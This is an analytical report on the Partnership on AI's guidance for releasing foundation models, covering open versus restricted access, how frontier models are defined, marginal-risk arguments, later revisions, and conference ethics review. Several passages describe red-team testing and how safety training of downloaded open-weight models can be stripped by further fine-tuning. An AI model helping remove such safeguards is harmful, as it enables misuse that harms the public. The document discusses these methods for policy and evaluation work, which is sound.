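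This gives outsiders a chance to find what the company missed, but no power over the release. Suppose evaluators get a model to explain how to disable a power station's safety system. Under PAI's baseline, the company should address the risk and adapt its plans accordingly. It could arguably do so by delaying the launch for six months, or by adding a content filter in an afternoon and launching the next morning. The evaluators could object more effectively if they were free to publish their findings, but PAI leaves the reporting to the company and, for frontier models, lets it withhold findings whose publication carries "sufficient risk of harm".

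For Advanced models under open access, PAI adds a test to the company's internal evaluation in which the red team tries to remove the model's safety features by training it further, as a malicious user could do after downloading the weights. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may stop refusing after a little extra training, so the company would learn little about what people will do with the model by testing only the original version. The test is part of the baseline for an Advanced model but only recommended for a specialized one.

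### Safeguards with and without control of the weights

The safeguards PAI suggests depend heavily on whether the developer keeps the weights. Under restricted access, the baseline for Advanced and frontier models includes terms of use, checks on customers' identity or eligibility, limits on how many requests they can send, and content filters. The developer should also keep testing whether users can bypass these controls.

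For openly released Advanced models, the baseline has two safeguards: a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and safety features that people cannot easily remove or bypass after release. The licence gives the developer grounds to sue violators, if it can identify them. The safety features would be more useful, but developers did not know how to build them reliably. PAI acknowledged that research on such features was at a fairly early stage in its 2024 checklist for open models, another part of the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*.

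This makes the baseline for open release hard to interpret. On a strict reading, a developer has not met the minimum and should not publish the weights if the model's safety training can be removed with a little extra training. That would rule out most open releases of Advanced models, which cannot be what PAI intended, since it wrote 19 guidelines for them. On a lenient reading, any attempt at safety training is enough. PAI does not specify how much skill or money an attacker should need before a feature counts as difficult to remove.

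Developers also have less control over open models after release. Under restricted access, PAI asks them to decide in advance when they would limit a model to fewer uses, suspend it or retire it. For open models, it can ask them only to decide when to stop hosting the model or change its licence. Monitoring is also weaker for open models. PAI suggests reading feedback on public forums and in the repositories where people download models. This is a reasonable way to learn about faults but a poor way to detect criminal use, because criminals are unlikely to post about it.

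### What PAI advises on withholding a model

A developer who selects a frontier model and open access gets two short paragraphs instead of the list. PAI recommends that such developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have established confidence in how they manage the risks. It explains that frontier models may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in use, so their risks of misuse and effects on society are uncertain. Open release may become viable later, as practices and norms mature, "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

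The writer of the personal blog timboucher.ca tried this combination soon after the launch and read PAI's answer as a fancier way of saying "don't do that." The writer objected, preferring to let a model's users work out their own approach to safety. The blogger's reading is understandable but too strong, because PAI recommends caution at first and keeps open release as a later option. In its 2024 comments, PAI said more clearly that developers should probe a frontier model for risks and assess how well their safeguards work before any open release.

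PAI did not specify how long the initial period should last, what would count as an adequate safeguard, or to whom the developer should demonstrate it. The maturing of norms also depends on the whole field, so even a careful company would have trouble knowing when it had waited long enough. A less careful one could offer its model through an interface for a month, hear of no serious harm, publish the weights and claim to have followed PAI's advice. Even the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in stages had not settled the question of misuse.

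Under its risk management guideline, PAI also asks developers to set up processes to define their own approach to release, "including when a model should not be released". This is a baseline practice in ten of the eleven lists, all except the one for research releases of specialized models. It is the most direct mention of withholding in the guidance, and it applies to ordinary models as well as frontier ones.

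PAI leaves the content of these rules entirely to the developer. It mentions independent safety boards and ethics reviews as examples of suitable processes, but does not suggest that a board should be able to block a launch. It recommends telling the public about internal governance only for frontier models, and does not make this part of the baseline. A company could therefore satisfy the baseline with a confidential policy that its chief executive will not release a model he considers unsafe, and outsiders could not find out whether he had followed it.

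The guidance does not set a capability, test score or amount of computing power at which PAI advises a developer to withhold a model. PAI does ask for thresholds in its guideline on jobs, which appears only in the list for frontier models under restricted access. There it asks developers to establish "clear thresholds" for when risks to the labour market are severe enough to disclose. It does not ask for equivalent thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

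One reason to leave thresholds out is that some of the risks are difficult to quantify. PAI describes these risks as speculative, meaning that people have not observed them repeatedly or studied them thoroughly. A score chosen in 2023 might also have become obsolete within a year. But without thresholds, people can hardly ever show that a company ignored PAI's advice, because the company can always claim to have weighed the risks and found them acceptable.

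The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published around the same time, went further. It described a process in which developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not in place. The government set no numbers itself, so developers still choose the thresholds, but if they publish them, outsiders can hold them to those thresholds. Some companies had begun publishing similar policies in September 2023, a month before PAI released its guidance. Twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

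PAI asks frontier developers to report a model's "key ingredients", such as its architecture and the computing power used to train it, but lets them withhold this information where reporting it would carry sufficient risk of harm. Developers of Advanced models get no such exception. The distinction is sensible because the details of a new method are most useful to imitators while few people know them, but PAI still had no way of telling whether a developer withheld information out of caution or for commercial reasons.

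### Why GPT-4 was not a frontier model

Three of PAI's four frontier questions require developers to ask how their model compares with others of its time: whether it is significantly more capable than the current state of the art, whether its scale greatly exceeds current standards, and whether it shows self-learning beyond that of current AI. An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model once others catch up.

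PAI set a high bar for frontier models. Its website lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of Advanced models, one type below frontier, although GPT-4 was widely considered the most capable publicly available model when PAI released the guidance. The October 2023 document includes no example models, so the list may have been added later. But the list also includes Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, so PAI probably wrote it at the launch or within a few months. The October document also says that the guidance covers models "from existing to frontier", which suggests that PAI thought of frontier models as ones that developers had yet to release.

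If so, PAI's caution about publishing frontier weights applied to almost no models on the market at first. Meta had already published the weights of Llama models. The 19 guidelines for Advanced models would apply to developers who published the weights of a similarly capable model, but they would not be advised against publishing.

PAI's frontier type depends mostly on a model's novelty rather than its danger. Under PAI's questions, a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack is an Advanced model unless it also meets one of the frontier questions, and PAI has a full list of guidelines for publishing such a model's weights. Suppose a university trains a modest model on the genetic sequences of viruses, and it turns out to be good at suggesting how to make them more infectious. The model breaks no record for size or general ability, so PAI would not advise the university to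 begin with restricted access. The university would have to decide on that itself, using its own rules on when not to release a model.

PAI's reason for using a relative standard is that the newest models are the least understood, so developers should be most careful with them. This supports extra caution at first, but it does not show that a model becomes safe to publish once rivals have built something better. If the rivals keep their weights private, criminals cannot download an equivalent model until the first open release.

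Unlike the other questions, the one about acting in the real world involves no comparison. PAI asks whether the developer lets the model execute commands or take actions directly through released interfaces or applications, "beyond passive information processing". A chatbot meets this criterion if it sends emails itself, but not if it only drafts them for the user to send. AI companies now call systems that act this way agents.

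### A leading open-weight model in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. A company might, for example, want to publish the weights of one of that year's strongest open models, together with a program that lets the model run commands on the user's computer. By that estimate, the model would be about as good as the best closed model was four months earlier.

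| PAI's frontier question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than the state of the art? | Probably no | A closed model was as good four months ago |
| Scale far beyond current standards? | Probably no | The company is catching up, and the leaders have probably used at least as much computing power |
| Self-learning beyond current AI? | Probably no | The best closed models are further ahead |
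| Able to act directly in the real world? | Yes | The company's own program carries out the model's commands |

If the company classifies its model by capability, scale or self-learning, the model is Advanced. The company would then follow the 19 guidelines for open access, test whether people can remove the safety features, publish a licence and release the weights. If it classifies the model by real-world action, the model is frontier, and PAI advises starting with staged release and restricted access.

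PAI's instructions favour the cautious answer, because one "yes" is enough and developers should choose the higher type when a model doesn't fit neatly. Yet PAI defines frontier models as ones that significantly advance on the current state of the art, and a model that is four months behind does not. The company could therefore reasonably argue from the definition that its model isn't a frontier model, though a critic could reasonably argue from the question that it is. In its 2024 checklist for frontier models under restricted access, which shares the title *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* with the other checklists, PAI wrote that a model "could be" a frontier model if it meets at least some of the criteria. That weakened the rule that one is enough without specifying how many are needed. But when PAI repeated its advice against immediate open release in that year's checklist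 for open models, it singled out self-learning and agents that act in the real world. On that reading, the company should probably not release its model openly straight away.

The answer about capability is also less certain than it looks, because PAI does not specify whether the state of the art includes closed models. A model four months behind the best existing model falls short if closed models count, but it might be a large advance over the models people can already download. The comparison with downloadable models would be more relevant to a decision about publishing weights, because a criminal who already has access to a closed model through an interface escapes its filters and the developer's monitoring when a similar model becomes available to download.

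The company could also try to avoid the question about real-world action by publishing only the weights. PAI asks what the developer enables through released interfaces or applications, and on a literal reading a file of weights is neither. Other programmers would write the software that lets the model act in the real world within days, but the company could still describe the model as Advanced. A broader reading, in which training a model to issue commands already counts as enabling it to act, would close this loophole. But because agents are far more common now than they were in 2023, it would also cover many ordinary models, and PAI's advice to be cautious with unprecedented systems would then apply to them too.

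### GPT-6 Astra under restricted access

OpenAI launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 under restricted access. PAI's frontier questions make much less difference here, because all 22 guidelines would apply to OpenAI if Astra is a frontier model and 19 would apply if it is an Advanced model. The frontier list adds responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and the disclosure of severe risks to jobs, and it tightens some other practices.

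Astra is probably a frontier model on at least one of PAI's questions. OpenAI might dispute how large an advance it is over earlier models, but it qualifies under PAI's 2023 rule if customers can use it as an agent that runs commands. Under the baseline, OpenAI would have written a pre-systems card before research began, forecast Astra's abilities, tested smaller versions, and tried the model in a limited setting before opening it to everyone. OpenAI would also have given outside evaluators enough access and time to test the model, checked who its customers were, and decided in advance what would make it restrict, suspend or retire the model.

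Nothing PAI advises in this case would prevent a launch. If the evaluators had found a serious danger, OpenAI would have had to address it and adapt its plans, but it would have judged for itself whether the changes were enough. It would also have set its own rules about when not to release a model.

The choice between judging Astra by its capability and by its real-world actions would matter again if OpenAI ever wanted to publish its weights. Judged by capability, Astra will stop being a frontier model once competitors surpass it, perhaps within months, and PAI's 19 guidelines for open release would then apply. Judged by real-world action, it would remain a frontier model for as long as OpenAI lets it run commands, and PAI would still advise starting with restricted access.

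## Whether the most capable models should be released openly

PAI advised developers of frontier models to begin with restricted access. This put it between two camps, and people from both had helped write the guidance. One camp wanted developers to keep publishing the weights of capable models unless someone could show that this made existing dangers worse. The other expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish at first. Both agreed that open release had brought large benefits so far, so they disagreed mostly about future models.

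### What open release offers

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes the benefits of openness and their limits. Its 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but they did not write on their employers' behalf.

Outsiders can examine a model much more closely when they have its weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people outside a company, especially members of the groups a technology harms, have often found problems that its developers missed. But the weights don't show where the training data came from or who labelled it, and nobody is obliged to examine the model.

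Researchers also need models that stay available. When a company retires a model it hosts, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. Safety filters can also hinder legitimate research. Scientists simulating how people behave online, for instance, need a model that will produce abusive language. Some questions can't be answered from the weights alone. To learn how a model became biased, for example, a researcher has to compare it with its training data.

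The economic argument for open release is that more firms can compete if they can adapt a model instead of renting one. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about too many products depending on the same few models. They compare this risk to the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, which exposed a huge number of computers at once. But open developers usually can't see how people use their models, so they have less information for improving them.

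Openness also affects who decides what a model may output. Kapoor and colleagues object that closed models impose "a monolithic view that is determined unilaterally by the foundation model developer". Stanford HAI's 2023 policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* had already listed the distribution of power among its main arguments for open models, along with competition and faster innovation.

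Meta, IBM and Hugging Face all supported openness, but in different ways. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. That October its vice president for AI research, Joelle Pineau, praised PAI's guidance as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for developing AI "through an open approach". She was also vice-chair of PAI's board and later one of Kapoor's co-authors. IBM's Francesca Rossi praised the consultation in her statement of support but did not mention open weights. IBM made its position clearer that December by founding the AI Alliance with Meta to promote open AI. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* cites the US Federal Trade Commission's view that open-weight models could reduce costs and give consumers more choice.

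In its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), Hugging Face told the US government that "all recent prominent closed models have been followed by an open comparable alternative". If so, withholding a model only delays when people can download something similar. Hugging Face's examples were GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA and Stable Diffusion. In each case, the developer widened access to its own model, so the examples are weak evidence that a rival will always release an open alternative.

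### Counting only the added risk

Critics of open release often listed the harmful things people could do with a downloaded model. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the increase in deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow.

To estimate the risk that open models add, an analyst first describes a specific threat, then works out how much of it would exist without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the threat and asks how easily people could defend against the increase. The analyst should state any assumptions and uncertainties.

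Suppose fraudsters cheat 100 people a month using ordinary tools, 120 using a closed chatbot, and 125 using an open model. The open model's marginal risk is 25 victims a month compared with ordinary tools but only five compared with the chatbot. Banning the open model would therefore protect about five people a month if fraudsters switched to the chatbot, and fewer if banks could easily block the new frauds. If the chatbot's operator then got better at catching fraudsters and cut the chatbot's figure to 105, the open model's marginal risk compared with the chatbot would rise to 20, even though the open model had not changed.

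Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks, scams and sexual images made without consent. They found that for most of these, earlier studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk. That was a fair criticism of the research in early 2024, but it did not show that the risk was small. They acknowledged that the risk would change as models and defences changed, and asked for more evidence.

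The approach works well for familiar threats like fraud, where people can count victims and adjust. It is harder to apply to rare disasters like biological attacks, because there is nothing to count until a new model has helped cause one, and the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

### The case for restricting access first

This difficulty is central to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argued that some models likely to appear in the near future could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that developers should not publish such models, "at least not initially".

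Seger and colleagues gave three main reasons against releasing the most capable models openly: the possible harm is extreme, publishing the weights could make that harm more likely and cannot be undone, and developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. They knew of no reliable way to stop users from removing a public model's safeguards, so a developer cannot assume that the model will remain as safe as it was in tests before release.

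Supporters of openness often compare AI models with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Publishing code tends to help defenders, because many people look for and fix bugs. Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models improved. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to study and are often difficult to fix. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a criminal exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

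The weakness of Seger and colleagues' case in 2023 was that it depended on a forecast. They acknowledged that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, though they saw early signs of dangerous abilities. They also accepted that open release had been good for most software and AI until then. They wanted developers to decide case by case whether to release a model openly, after a risk assessment that considered how others might alter it.

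As alternatives to open release, Seger and colleagues suggested staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and giving the public more say in how companies develop AI. These would preserve some of the benefits of open release, but they leave the developer in control of who gets access. OpenAI's terms for GPT-2, for example, required researchers to get the company's approval to publish their findings. Seger and colleagues did not expect developers to adopt good standards voluntarily, and called on governments to enforce them through liability law, licences or fines.

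About a month later, PAI published similar wording on frontier models. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was one of Seger's co-authors and a member of PAI's working group, so PAI heard this view. The wording may not have come from the paper, though, since staged release had been familiar since GPT-2.

### How PAI's position developed in 2024

PAI wanted its guidance to be acceptable to both sides. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the work, described it in the *PAI Model Deployment Guidance Press Release* as bridging "different outlooks on risks" among AI scientists and ethicists. PAI's main lesson from the public comments was that it should also advise companies that alter foundation models, host them or build products on them.

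The Partnership on AI (2024) submitted comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency preparing a report for the president on open models. In its comments, PAI adopted the marginal-risk test and argued that the government should place special restrictions on open models only where the best evidence showed that they were necessary and proportionate. It had also endorsed an open letter defending openness, organised by two of its Partners, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

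In the same comments, PAI repeated its advice to restrict frontier models at first, which is hard to reconcile with its marginal-risk test. PAI applied that test to "specific safety guidance" for open models as well as to legal restrictions, so its own guidance should have had to pass it. But PAI advised caution because a frontier model may have dangerous abilities nobody has discovered, which is a reason to act before the evidence exists. PAI tried to connect the two positions by treating the irreversibility of open release as part of the marginal risk. This is sensible, but it weakens the test considerably, because every open release is irreversible.

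On 11 April 2024 the Partnership on AI (PAI) and GitHub held a workshop for 50 experts. In its account of the event, *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, PAI reported that developers had released 149 foundation models in 2023 and that almost two thirds of them were open, up from one third in 2021. Research had not yet found that open models were significantly more dangerous than closed ones, but PAI thought open models might make it easier to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

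The workshop's main question was how to reduce the harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility". This largely assumed open release, which made sense for models that people could already download but left little room to ask whether a developer should publish a particular model at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy research organisation, held a similar meeting in Italy later that month to record where people with different views on open models were beginning to agree and to identify questions that needed more research.

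### Duties for those who adapt, host and build

PAI published the results in July 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) lists 15 measures. Ten are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Most came from the 2023 guidance, but the paper adds which companies are best placed to carry out each one. PAI repeated the list with small changes in the expanded edition of its guidance that November.

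| Who | What PAI asks of them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, who train an existing model further for a particular purpose | Add safeguards suited to that purpose, try to keep the original ones, and help to test the model | Small teams may lack the money, and cannot foresee every misuse |
| Hosting services, which offer models for others to download or run | Moderate the models they host, act on reports, penalise users who break the rules, and decide when to stop hosting a model | They cannot see what people do with downloaded copies |
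| Application developers, who build products on a model | Filter outputs, label AI-generated content, watch for misuse, and penalise users who break the rules | They control only their own product |

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate this with sexual images made without consent. The original developer can remove harmful material from the training data, and companies or people who adapt the model can add filters. A hosting service can take down models that someone has tailored to make such images. Application developers can detect the images and let victims report them, and social networks can limit how far they spread.

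The main advantage of dividing the work is that each company can compensate for another's failure. Someone who downloads a model, alters it at home and sends the images privately would escape nearly all of these measures, although clean training data might still make the images harder to produce. PAI also worried that with so many companies involved, each might assume another was dealing with the problem.

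Srikumar and colleagues distinguish reckless use from deliberate misuse. Clear instructions and good safety tools help a careless programmer, but a criminal will ignore them. Deliberate misuse may require measures outside AI, such as better security at biological laboratories. They compare the problem with encrypted messaging. Critics had argued that companies could not detect abuse without reading people's messages, but studies found that effective measures did not always require reading them.

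Hosting services can refuse to distribute a model, a power the original developer loses on release. In that respect they resemble the conferences and journals PAI addressed in 2021. PAI suggested, only as an option, that hosts could check the documentation of certain models before accepting them. It warned that such checks would be awkward for programmers who update their work constantly, and might turn a neutral host into a publisher. Even a strict host could not prevent people from sharing the files elsewhere.

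PAI also acknowledged the weaknesses of licences. Usually only the rights holder, or someone acting for them, can enforce one. Bans on particular uses also conflict with the traditions of open-source software, so a careful developer that publishes a responsible licence could lose users to a less careful one that sets fewer conditions.

### Whether PAI kept its caution

PAI never withdrew its advice on frontier models. It repeated it in its comments to the NTIA, in the July document and in November, and a copy of its website from July 2026 still had the original two paragraphs. But the advice became less prominent. Srikumar and colleagues put it in a margin note to a sentence where they admitted that risk thresholds that might weigh against open release "are not yet articulated". They wanted researchers to identify the test results that should make a developer hesitate. Governments and companies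 had made shared thresholds a priority at the Seoul summit that May.

Srikumar and colleagues also narrowed the advice, as PAI did again in November, to models with unprecedented self-learning and models that can act in the real world. A developer reading only the 2024 documents could conclude that a model that only answers questions needs no special caution, even if it is far more capable than any other. The website still has all four of the 2023 questions, so PAI may have shortened the advice without changing its policy.

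In November, PAI placed the advice under staged release, which developers "could use". It also published three checklists for scenarios that Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes as needing distinct approaches: frontier models under restricted access, frontier models in closed development, and Advanced models under open release. It again published no checklist for frontier models under open release, although the two camps disagreed most about this case.

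Srikumar and colleagues suggested releasing models in stages, first to a few trusted partners, then to a wider group of researchers and other developers, and finally to everyone. They acknowledged that people were still debating which models needed a staged release. PAI was wary of hurried legislation as well as hurried release. Its *From Code to Consumer*, published with the July document, warns that regulating too quickly, without understanding where the technology is going, could harm users and society.

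### What later evidence suggests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first openly available language models since GPT-2. To assess their marginal risk before the release, it trained the larger model to be as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity and estimated what a hostile user might achieve. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other developers' open models. OpenAI gave these results as one reason for releasing the models.

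This is a stricter version of the test PAI recommends for openly released Advanced models, and it shows that a developer can estimate marginal risk before publishing. It also meets Seger and colleagues' demand that assessments consider altered models. The main reservation is that OpenAI chose the tests for its own product and judged the results. A well-funded attacker might also find ways to improve the model that OpenAI's researchers did not try.

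Another problem with comparing new models to existing open ones is that the baseline changes with every release. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the one before. Each release looks harmless by comparison, but after five of them attackers have a model about 28% more useful than the one they started with. Marginal risk is a good way to judge a single release, but a government or an industry cannot use it alone to judge when the total risk has become too high.

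Seger and colleagues' forecast looks stronger than it did in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than showing that the models do help, and the companies may have been cautious. However, the companies mostly controlled these models, and a developer that published the weights of an equally capable model could not rely on the same safeguards.

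That report also concluded that the safeguards of open models are easier to remove than those of closed models. PAI said developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before releasing a frontier model openly. On this evidence, developers still can't do that with safety features built into the model. They can try to show, as OpenAI did, that the model is not dangerous enough to need safeguards, but this will become harder as models improve.

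Hugging Face's claim that open alternatives soon follow closed models has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, so buyers seem to have real alternatives to the closed companies, as supporters of openness hoped. Withholding a model may therefore gain only a few months. But the estimate measures general ability, and open models could be further behind or closer in a dangerous speciality such as virus design.

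A four-month gap between the best closed and open models still gives defenders some warning, because closed developers can see what a new kind of model does before anyone can download one like it. This warning depends on the leading companies keeping their weights private. The developer of the strongest open model has less to gain from delaying release, because a rival may soon publish something almost as good.

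## Who took part, who endorsed the guidance and who followed it

Several of the companies that decide whether to publish model weights also helped the Partnership on AI (PAI) write its advice on that decision. An organisation can help write guidance, praise it, announce that it follows it, or change a release because of it. PAI has documented the help and praise in detail. It is much harder to show that anyone changed a release, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps its weights private to make money or because PAI advised it.

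### The people and ideas behind the 2021 paper

In its 2021 white paper, the Partnership on AI (PAI) thanks nine people for significant contributions and another 20 for feedback. Eight of the 20 worked at Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, Facebook or OpenAI, in some cases alongside a university post. PAI notes that their views are not necessarily their employers', so the names are evidence that staff at these companies commented on the advice, but little evidence that the companies endorsed it.

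Some contributors' earlier work influenced PAI. Miles Brundage of OpenAI had co-written the company's account of releasing GPT-2 in stages. PAI cited that release as a sign of growing interest in responsible publication, so the release cannot have been an effect of PAI's paper. Brent Hecht, who worked at Microsoft and Northwestern University, had led a 2018 proposal that peer reviewers should consider the harm computing research might do. PAI acknowledged that its advice on peer review built on that proposal.

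Carina Prunkl, Carolyn Ashurst and Markus Anderljung also gave feedback. They had co-written an article on the impact statements that the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2020, and PAI repeated the article's call for guidance and example statements. Ashurst and Anderljung later joined the working group for the 2023 guidance, as did Reena Jana of Google, another of the 20. Because the same few people contributed to several of these texts, similar wording in two of them is poor evidence that one led to the other.

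PAI's project began in 2019, so its events and conversations could have influenced the field before the paper came out, but PAI did not claim this. Its 2020 job notice, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, described the NeurIPS requirement and OpenAI's staged release as steps other organisations had taken. PAI thought poor coordination and a lack of resources were holding back wider adoption, and it wanted to hire a researcher to find out more.

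### What conferences changed, and when

Conferences now have several rules that resemble PAI's recommendations. The dates suggest that most of them came from elsewhere.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Hecht and others propose that peer reviewers consider negative impacts |
| 2020 | NeurIPS requires an impact statement in every paper |
| 2020 | EMNLP, a language-processing conference, has an ethics review committee |
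| March 2021 | NeurIPS introduces a checklist for authors |
| May 2021 | PAI publishes its six recommendations |
| 2022 | The main language-processing conferences have a checklist, largely based on the NeurIPS one |
| 2025 | EMNLP begins publishing each accepted paper's completed checklist |

NeurIPS did not count the 2020 statement towards a paper's page limit. Its 2021 checklist covers societal impact, research ethics, transparency and reproducibility. PAI welcomed the checklist as a positive step in its own paper, published six weeks after NeurIPS announced the checklist.

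Grace Abuhamad, one of the nine main contributors to PAI's paper, and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors about writing the NeurIPS 2020 statements, and PAI's paper cites their survey. Ashurst and others later collected the statements from every paper at the conference. They concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and good incentives, which fits PAI's own worry about empty phrases.

NeurIPS warns in its guidelines that it will reject papers without the checklist before they reach reviewers, a penalty that PAI could never impose. Authors therefore have to complete the form, though they may not think hard about their answers. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook also includes a code of ethics that covers the effects of research on society and the environment.

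ICML, another large machine learning conference, gave authors unlimited space for an impact statement in 2026. PAI had suggested that conferences be flexible about length, but it took the idea from NeurIPS. In 2024, ICML had an ethics review for flagged papers and directed readers to NeurIPS for a fuller explanation of the categories, which included legal compliance and research integrity issues such as plagiarism. By 2025, within about a year of the European Union passing its AI Act, ICML had added the act to its examples of laws that authors should bear in mind.

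### The language conferences' ethics review

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for language processing, have come close to the separate review of risky papers that PAI recommended. Slides by Bender (2024), a linguist who co-chaired one of these reviews, describe their early history. EMNLP had two ethics chairs and six committee members in 2020. The next year NAACL, another ACL conference, had two chairs and 39 members, and it reviewed every flagged paper, partly to educate people. EMNLP's committee is older than PAI's paper, and NAACL's reviewers must have done most of their work before PAI published in May 2021, because the conference took place that June.

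According to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, the ethics chairs now make sure that qualified ethics reviewers examine papers that raise concerns, then send recommendations to the programme chairs, who run the conference. They also maintain a standing pool of ethics reviewers for future conferences. PAI had proposed a similar resource for the whole field, a database of experts who could advise on risk.

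ACL Rolling Review, the service that manages submissions for these conferences, asks ethics reviewers in its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* to judge papers by the ACL's code of ethics, not by the laws of their own country. Reviewers should also suggest how authors could address each problem, which is similar to PAI's advice to look first for a way to publish. The review covers harmful applications, but also research ethics in general, so reviewers spend some of their time on matters unrelated to misuse.

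If a team submitted a method for imitating someone's writing style from three emails, ordinary reviewers under PAI's scheme would judge whether the paper discussed fraud properly, and separate experts would decide whether it was too dangerous to publish. At an ACL conference, an ordinary reviewer can also recommend rejection because of the fraud risk. In its advice on ethics review, the ACL stresses that ethics committees should not discourage reviewers from doing this, and it hopes such concerns will become part of standard review. PAI wanted to keep the two jobs apart, but an advantage of the ACL's approach is that someone considers the ethics of every paper, including those nobody flags.

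According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers flag a "huge majority" of papers without giving a reason, and many others because a section is missing, which creates extra work for the ethics chairs. PAI had let each conference decide who should flag papers. The ACL's experience suggests that this decision matters a lot, because sorting through careless flags leaves less time to review dangerous papers.

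The ACL also keeps some of the records that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute asked for. The ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* has columns for how many papers each conference flagged, reviewed, accepted with conditions and rejected on ethical grounds. It is meant to help future chairs estimate their workload. The institute also wanted publishers to give their reasons for rejecting each paper.

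In 2022 the language conferences also had a checklist for authors. ACL Rolling Review says it based the checklist mainly on the NeurIPS checklist and two others from language processing, one on the use of data and one on reproducing results. PAI's paper is not among these sources. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that it would publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, which lets readers compare authors' answers with the paper itself. The checklists cover the potential impacts of the work and how much computing it used, two of the three things PAI had asked authors to report.

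It is unclear whether this has made research more responsible. *Who Annotates in NLP*, a study of how papers published between 2018 and 2025 report on the people who labelled their data, notes that there is little quantitative evidence on whether the ACL checklist has improved practice. There is a similar lack of evidence about PAI's recommendations. Even if a conference had copied them word for word, it would need to measure whether authors behaved differently.

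Publishers can also drop a paper without any formal process. In June 2020 a large group of researchers signed an open letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, after a university announced that Springer, an academic publisher, would publish it. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference, which had rejected it. PAI used this case to argue that conferences should have clear rules, since the public dispute had damaged reputations before anyone explained the decision.

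### Who wrote and praised the 2023 guidance

The Partnership on AI (PAI) developed its deployment guidance with people from more than 40 institutions. Its safety committee began discussing the subject in 2022, and a workshop hosted with IBM in April 2023 formally started the project. PAI names 15 people in the working group, eight from companies that develop AI, five from research or policy organisations and two from PAI.

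| Company | Member of the working group | Supporter quoted by PAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jared Mueller | None |
| Apple | Jerremy Holland | Holland, as chair of PAI's board |
| Google | Reena Jana | Jana |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart | None |
| IBM | Joshua New | Francesca Rossi |
| Meta | Harrison Rudolph | Joelle Pineau |
| Microsoft | Jessica Young | Eric Horvitz |
| OpenAI | David Robinson | None |

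PAI adds that nobody should read the guidance as representing the views of these people or their organisations. The disclaimer made it easier for employees to take part, because their company did not have to agree to every sentence. It also means that a company's place in the table is no evidence that it accepted the advice. Anthropic took part although PAI does not list it among its 2025 Partners, so a company did not have to be a member to help write the guidance.

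PAI's website quotes ten supporters. Six were current or former members of PAI's board, including its chair and two vice-chairs. Two sat on the committee that oversaw PAI's safety work, and the other two belonged to the working group. Their praise may be sincere, but none of them was an independent judge of the guidance.

The supporters mostly praised PAI's consultation process. Rossi asked governments to learn from it, and Jatin Aythora of the BBC liked the range of perspectives. Anderljung thought the project could "set a normative baseline for responsible development". Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the guidance but wanted regulation updated urgently. None of the ten promised that their organisation would follow the guidance.

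This made sense because PAI had published a draft and was asking for comments. Holland and Pineau both mentioned the comments in their statements. It would have been strange for Meta to commit to a text that might change within months. After the comment period, PAI could have asked companies to sign a revised version, as governments did with the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Instead, PAI added advice for other companies in the supply chain and reissued parts of the guidance as checklists.

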